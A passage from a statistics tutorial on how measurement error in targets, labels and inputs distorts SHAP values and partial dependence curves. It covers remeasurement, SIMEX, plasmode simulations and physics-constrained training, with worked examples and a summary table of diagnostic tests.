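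If an input fails the test, its apparent importance could be due to chance. A pass shows only that the model's use of the input is probably not an accident of the sample. Humidity in the soil example would pass easily, although it has no effect on growth. Lee and colleagues describe filtering out noise inputs as an indirect measure of validity. Filtering doesn't test the ranking of the inputs that pass.

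### Measuring some cases again

Measuring a random sample of cases a second time makes it possible to estimate the size of an instrument's random error. The correlation between the first and second readings estimates λ, the reliability ratio used in regression calibration. Half the variance of the differences between the paired readings estimates the error variance.

Small subsets give imprecise estimates. The table assumes a true λ of 0.5, normally distributed data, and a recorded slope of 1, so the correct slope is 2.

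| Cases measured twice | Typical 95% interval for λ | Slope after dividing by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| 250 | 0.40 to 0.59 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| 750 | 0.44 to 0.55 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

Comparing repeated readings does not reveal errors they share. If half of the error variance comes from a drift that lasts all day, two readings on the same day have a correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the corrected slope is 1.33.

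If researchers can't repeat the measurements, they can at least try a range of plausible error variances. Nab did this for the blood pressure example, assuming a variance between 37 and 59, with 48 the most likely. Regression calibration then gave effects between 1.75 and 2.38, compared with 1.18 without correction. The size of the effect is uncertain, but correction makes it larger throughout the assumed range.

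More accurate measurements of the target can reveal systematic errors. An analyst can then train a second model to predict the error, which is the recorded value minus the more accurate one, from the inputs. Because the SHAP values for a sum of models are the sums of each model's SHAP values, those of the second model estimate the false part of the original explanation. For example, suppose the growth sensor's error rises by 0.5 cm per degree of temperature, temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the rest of the error has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Remeasuring 100 plants would then estimate the false slope to within about 0.1 cm per degree.

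For class labels, two people can label the same cases independently. If each is wrong with probability q, they disagree in a share D = 2q(1 − q) of the cases, which gives

$$1-2q=\sqrt{1-2D}$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which random flips shrink SHAP values on the probability scale. If two labelers disagree on 32% of the labels, the flip rate q is 20% and the factor is 0.6. If both labelers misjudge the same blurry images, they will disagree too rarely and the estimate of q will be too low. Checking the labels against an expert's correct answers avoids this problem and can also show whether errors depend on the class or the inputs. If the expert finds 20 errors in 100 labels, the 95% interval is about 13% to 29% for q and 0.42 to 0.73 for the factor.

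### Simulation-extrapolation

Once the error variance is known, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates what the error did to the explanation. The idea is to make the data worse by known amounts and follow the trend backwards:

1. Estimate the variance of the input's error, Var(U).
2. Add random numbers with variance s × Var(U) to the recorded input, usually for s = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. Refit the model, compute the attribution, and average the results over 50 or more repetitions for each s.
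4. Plot the averages against the total noise, 1 + s, fit a curve, and extend it back to zero noise, where s = −1.

Consider the water meter again, with a true slope of 2 and λ = 0.5. The true amounts and the meter's errors both have a variance of 1. With unlimited data, the refits give these results:

| Total noise (1 = the meter's own) | PD slope | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
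| 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The answer depends heavily on the curve:

| Curve fitted to the five points | PD slope at zero noise | Mean absolute SHAP value at zero noise |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Quadratic | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Rational, a + b/(c + s) | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| Correct value | 2.00 | 1.60 |

The rational curve is exact for the slope because the attenuated slope is 2/(2 + s). Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, explain that the quadratic undercorrects because it bends equally everywhere, while the true curve bends more sharply as the noise approaches zero. They add that a little undercorrection can be useful because it makes the estimate less variable. Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll (2003), in *The simulation extrapolation method for fitting generalized linear models*, use the quadratic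 by default in their software. They consider it conservative and warn that the rational curve is often numerically less stable.

The plot can't show whether the meter is noisy. Adding the same noise to readings from an exact meter would produce the same five points if the amounts of water had a variance of 2 and the true slope were 1. The correction comes entirely from the assumed error variance. With the rational curve, assuming half the true error variance gives a slope of 1.33, and assuming one and a half times as much as the true value gives 4.

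Nab's simulations used the quadratic curve, which helps explain the median bias of −19%. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so fewer of them contained the true effect. In linear regression with 10,000 cases, only 53% of the 95% intervals did.

SIMEX can also correct a whole PD curve if the researcher extrapolates its height separately at each input value. In *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on curves with one noisy input and a yes-or-no outcome. One team generated the data, and other teams analysed them, at first without knowing the true curves or the size of the errors. The table gives the curves' average squared error in log-odds, multiplied by 1,000, for penalised splines, a type of smooth curve.

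| True shape | Exact input | Pointwise SIMEX | Regression calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-shape | 5.1 | 5.9 | 85.7 |
| Straight line | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Threshold below the median | 1.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Threshold above the median | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26.5 |
| Levelling off | 2.1 | 14.1 | 10.3 |

The teams had expected SIMEX to do worst, and they are still investigating why it did best overall. Nab preferred regression calibration, but that study measured the bias of a single slope, which calibration corrects well. Calibration leaves the bends in curves blurred, as in the earlier toxin example. Sedki and colleagues don't report uncorrected curves, so their results show how the corrections rank but not how much each one improved on no correction.

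SIMEX requires only refits, so in principle it works with boosted trees, for which LatentNN is unsuitable, though neither study tested this. In *Simulation Extrapolation*, Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues consider the method suitable for any error that a computer can simulate. This includes flipped labels, and Lederer and Seibold's *simex* software has a version for misclassified categories. If 20% of labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels shrinks the SHAP values from 0.6 to 0.36 of their true size. The logarithm of this fraction falls linearly with each such round of flipping, so extrapolating on the log scale recovers the true size.

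SIMEX can reveal when a model with several inputs attributes part of a noisy input's effect to a proxy. In the soil example, doubling the probe's error variance lowers the coefficient for moisture from 0.26 to 0.15 and raises that for humidity from 0.59 to 0.68. These opposite trends are a useful warning of the shift, but quadratic extrapolation corrects only part of it, giving 0.44 for moisture and 0.45 for humidity instead of the correct values of 1 and 0.

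The correction can do harm when the errors are correlated with another input. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) proves that in linear regression, SIMEX can then increase the bias in the coefficient of an exactly measured input. Suppose a detector's error has a correlation of 0.5 with room temperature, which has no effect on the target, and that all the variances are 1. The model gives temperature a coefficient of −0.29, and SIMEX with the exact curve changes it to −0.67. The bias grows because the noise that SIMEX adds is independent of temperature, unlike the real error.

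If several inputs are noisy, the simulation must add errors to all of them with the right correlations. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes very little work on this. In a simulated example by Hardin and colleagues, two noisy inputs with independent errors had true coefficients of 3 and 4, and SIMEX raised the estimates from 2.04 and 2.95 to 2.76 and 3.89.

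### Repeating the analysis with a known answer

A known-truth simulation tests the whole analysis at once. It keeps the real inputs, with their correlations and odd distributions, and replaces only the targets:

1. Choose a formula, calculate a target for every case, and add noise to it.
2. Compute SHAP values and PD curves for the formula itself.
3. Add realistic errors to the inputs, train the model on these noisy inputs, and explain it exactly as in the real analysis.
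4. Compare the two explanations, and repeat with new noise.

*Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (2023) calls simulations "plasmode" if they combine real inputs with artificial outcomes. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) did this with 13 public datasets, replacing the recorded outcomes with ones generated from smooth, stepped and other functions. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) instead used the predictions of fitted models as the outcomes. Predictions make the formula behind the outcomes more realistic, but a model fitted to noisy inputs already has flattened slopes and blurred thresholds.

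The second step separates two sources of error. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) applied its explanation method first to the true function and then to models fitted to noisy samples. Mistakes in explaining the true function come from the method, and additional mistakes in explaining a fitted model come from that model.

If the researcher adds the noise first and then calculates the targets from the noisy inputs, the model's data contain no measurement error and the test is too easy. *When bad adjustment looks good* (2026) discusses similar mistakes in simulations of medical treatments and requires that the reported true effect follow from the formula that generated the outcomes. The score that compares the explanations also needs a test. Selbæk and Hammer suggest giving it two explanations, one known to be better than the other. This test would have exposed the flawed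 score in the steel furnace experiment.

Real inputs already contain noise, which can make the simulation understate the distortion. In the soil example, the true correlation between moisture and humidity is 0.8, but the cheap probe's errors lower the recorded correlation to 0.57. If a researcher treats the recorded moisture as exact, generates growth from it, and adds new errors with λ = 0.5, moisture ranks first, with a mean absolute SHAP value 1.7 times that of humidity, whereas humidity ranks first in the real analysis. To avoid this, the researcher has to generate plausible true values with the correct spread and correlations before adding the errors, which requires an estimate of λ.

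A formula in which the input of interest has no effect is especially useful. If the analysis ranks humidity first when simulated growth depends only on moisture, humidity's high rank in the real data is not evidence that it matters. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it applies only to the formulas and errors in the simulation, which won't include a confounder or sensor fault that the researcher didn't think of.

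### Forcing PD curves to agree with physics

Researchers sometimes know what shape a PD curve should have. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train a network to match such a curve while it learns from the data. Training minimizes

$$(1-\kappa)\times\text{squared prediction error}+\kappa\times\text{squared gap between the PD curve and the known curve}$$

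where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The researcher can specify the whole curve or only its form, such as a logarithm, whose coefficients are then learned during training.

The constraint helped most when data were scarce. On a simulated function with correlated inputs, constrained networks trained on 50 cases predicted about as well as an unconstrained network trained on 300, or much better if the constraint covered an evenly spaced grid of input values. Claes and colleagues also predicted the strength of concrete, which they assumed to rise with the logarithm of its age. They trained networks only on samples up to 15 days old and tested them on older ones. Unconstrained networks did badly, but those with a logarithmic constraint over the full range of ages did almost as well as networks trained on all ages.

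These results show little about noise. In the simulated regression problems, the target noise always had a variance of 1, which was only about 4% of the target's variance in one problem, and the inputs had no added errors. The gains in small samples suggest that the constraint reduces the random variation caused by target noise, but measuring this would require an experiment with several noise levels.

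For the noisy water meter, a constraint that specifies only a straight line changes nothing, and the learned slope stays at 1 instead of the correct 2. If the researcher specifies a slope of 2 and applies the constraint at the recorded inputs, the network learns a slope of 1 + κ. Claes and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the one with the smallest validation error. With data from the noisy meter, this method would select 0.25, giving a slope of 1.25, because the correct slope predicts worse from noisy readings.

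A wrong constraint also appears in the PD curve. With κ = 0.5 and a specified slope of −2, the network would learn a slope of −0.5, even though growth in the data increases with water. Claes and colleagues tried a wrong constraint on the concrete data, specifying a square root instead of a logarithm, and the PD curves followed the square root. A curve that training has forced on a model is therefore no longer evidence for the physics behind it, since the curve would look much the same if the physics were wrong.

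When training covered all ages, the logarithm improved predictions in small samples and the square root didn't, which is some evidence for the logarithm. But the two constraints predicted about equally well for concrete older than the training samples, so those predictions didn't show which formula was right. If a constraint makes predictions worse, either the assumed physics or the data could be wrong. An unconstrained model gives a fairer test of the physics, and its PD curve should be reported alongside the constrained one.

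### Which test reveals which error

| Type of error | Test that can reveal it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random target noise in a small sample | Shuffled targets, random inputs, or confidence bands from refits | The input is no more important than noise, or the band is wide |
| Systematic target error | Careful measurements of the target for a random subset | The inputs predict the differences from the recorded values |
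| Random label flips | Two independent labelers, or an expert | Frequent disagreement or errors |
| Label flips that depend on the inputs | An expert check of a random subset | The error rate changes with an input |
| Random error in an input | Repeated readings for its size, then SIMEX for its effect | Readings correlate weakly, and the corrected slope is much steeper |
| Berkson error, such as group averages | Exact measurements of individual cases | True values vary among cases with the same recorded value |
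| Credit that moves to a proxy | SIMEX, or a simulation in which the proxy has no effect | The proxy gains importance as noise increases, or ranks high in the simulation |
| Noise shared between instruments | A better instrument on a subset | One input predicts another's error |
| Predictions for combinations that never occur | Known-truth simulation with the real inputs | The model's PD curve differs from the formula's even without added noise |
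| A few wrong records | New measurements or, in some fields, recalculation from first principles | The new value is far from the recorded one |
| An unrecorded common cause | None of these tests | An experiment that changes the input gives a different effect |
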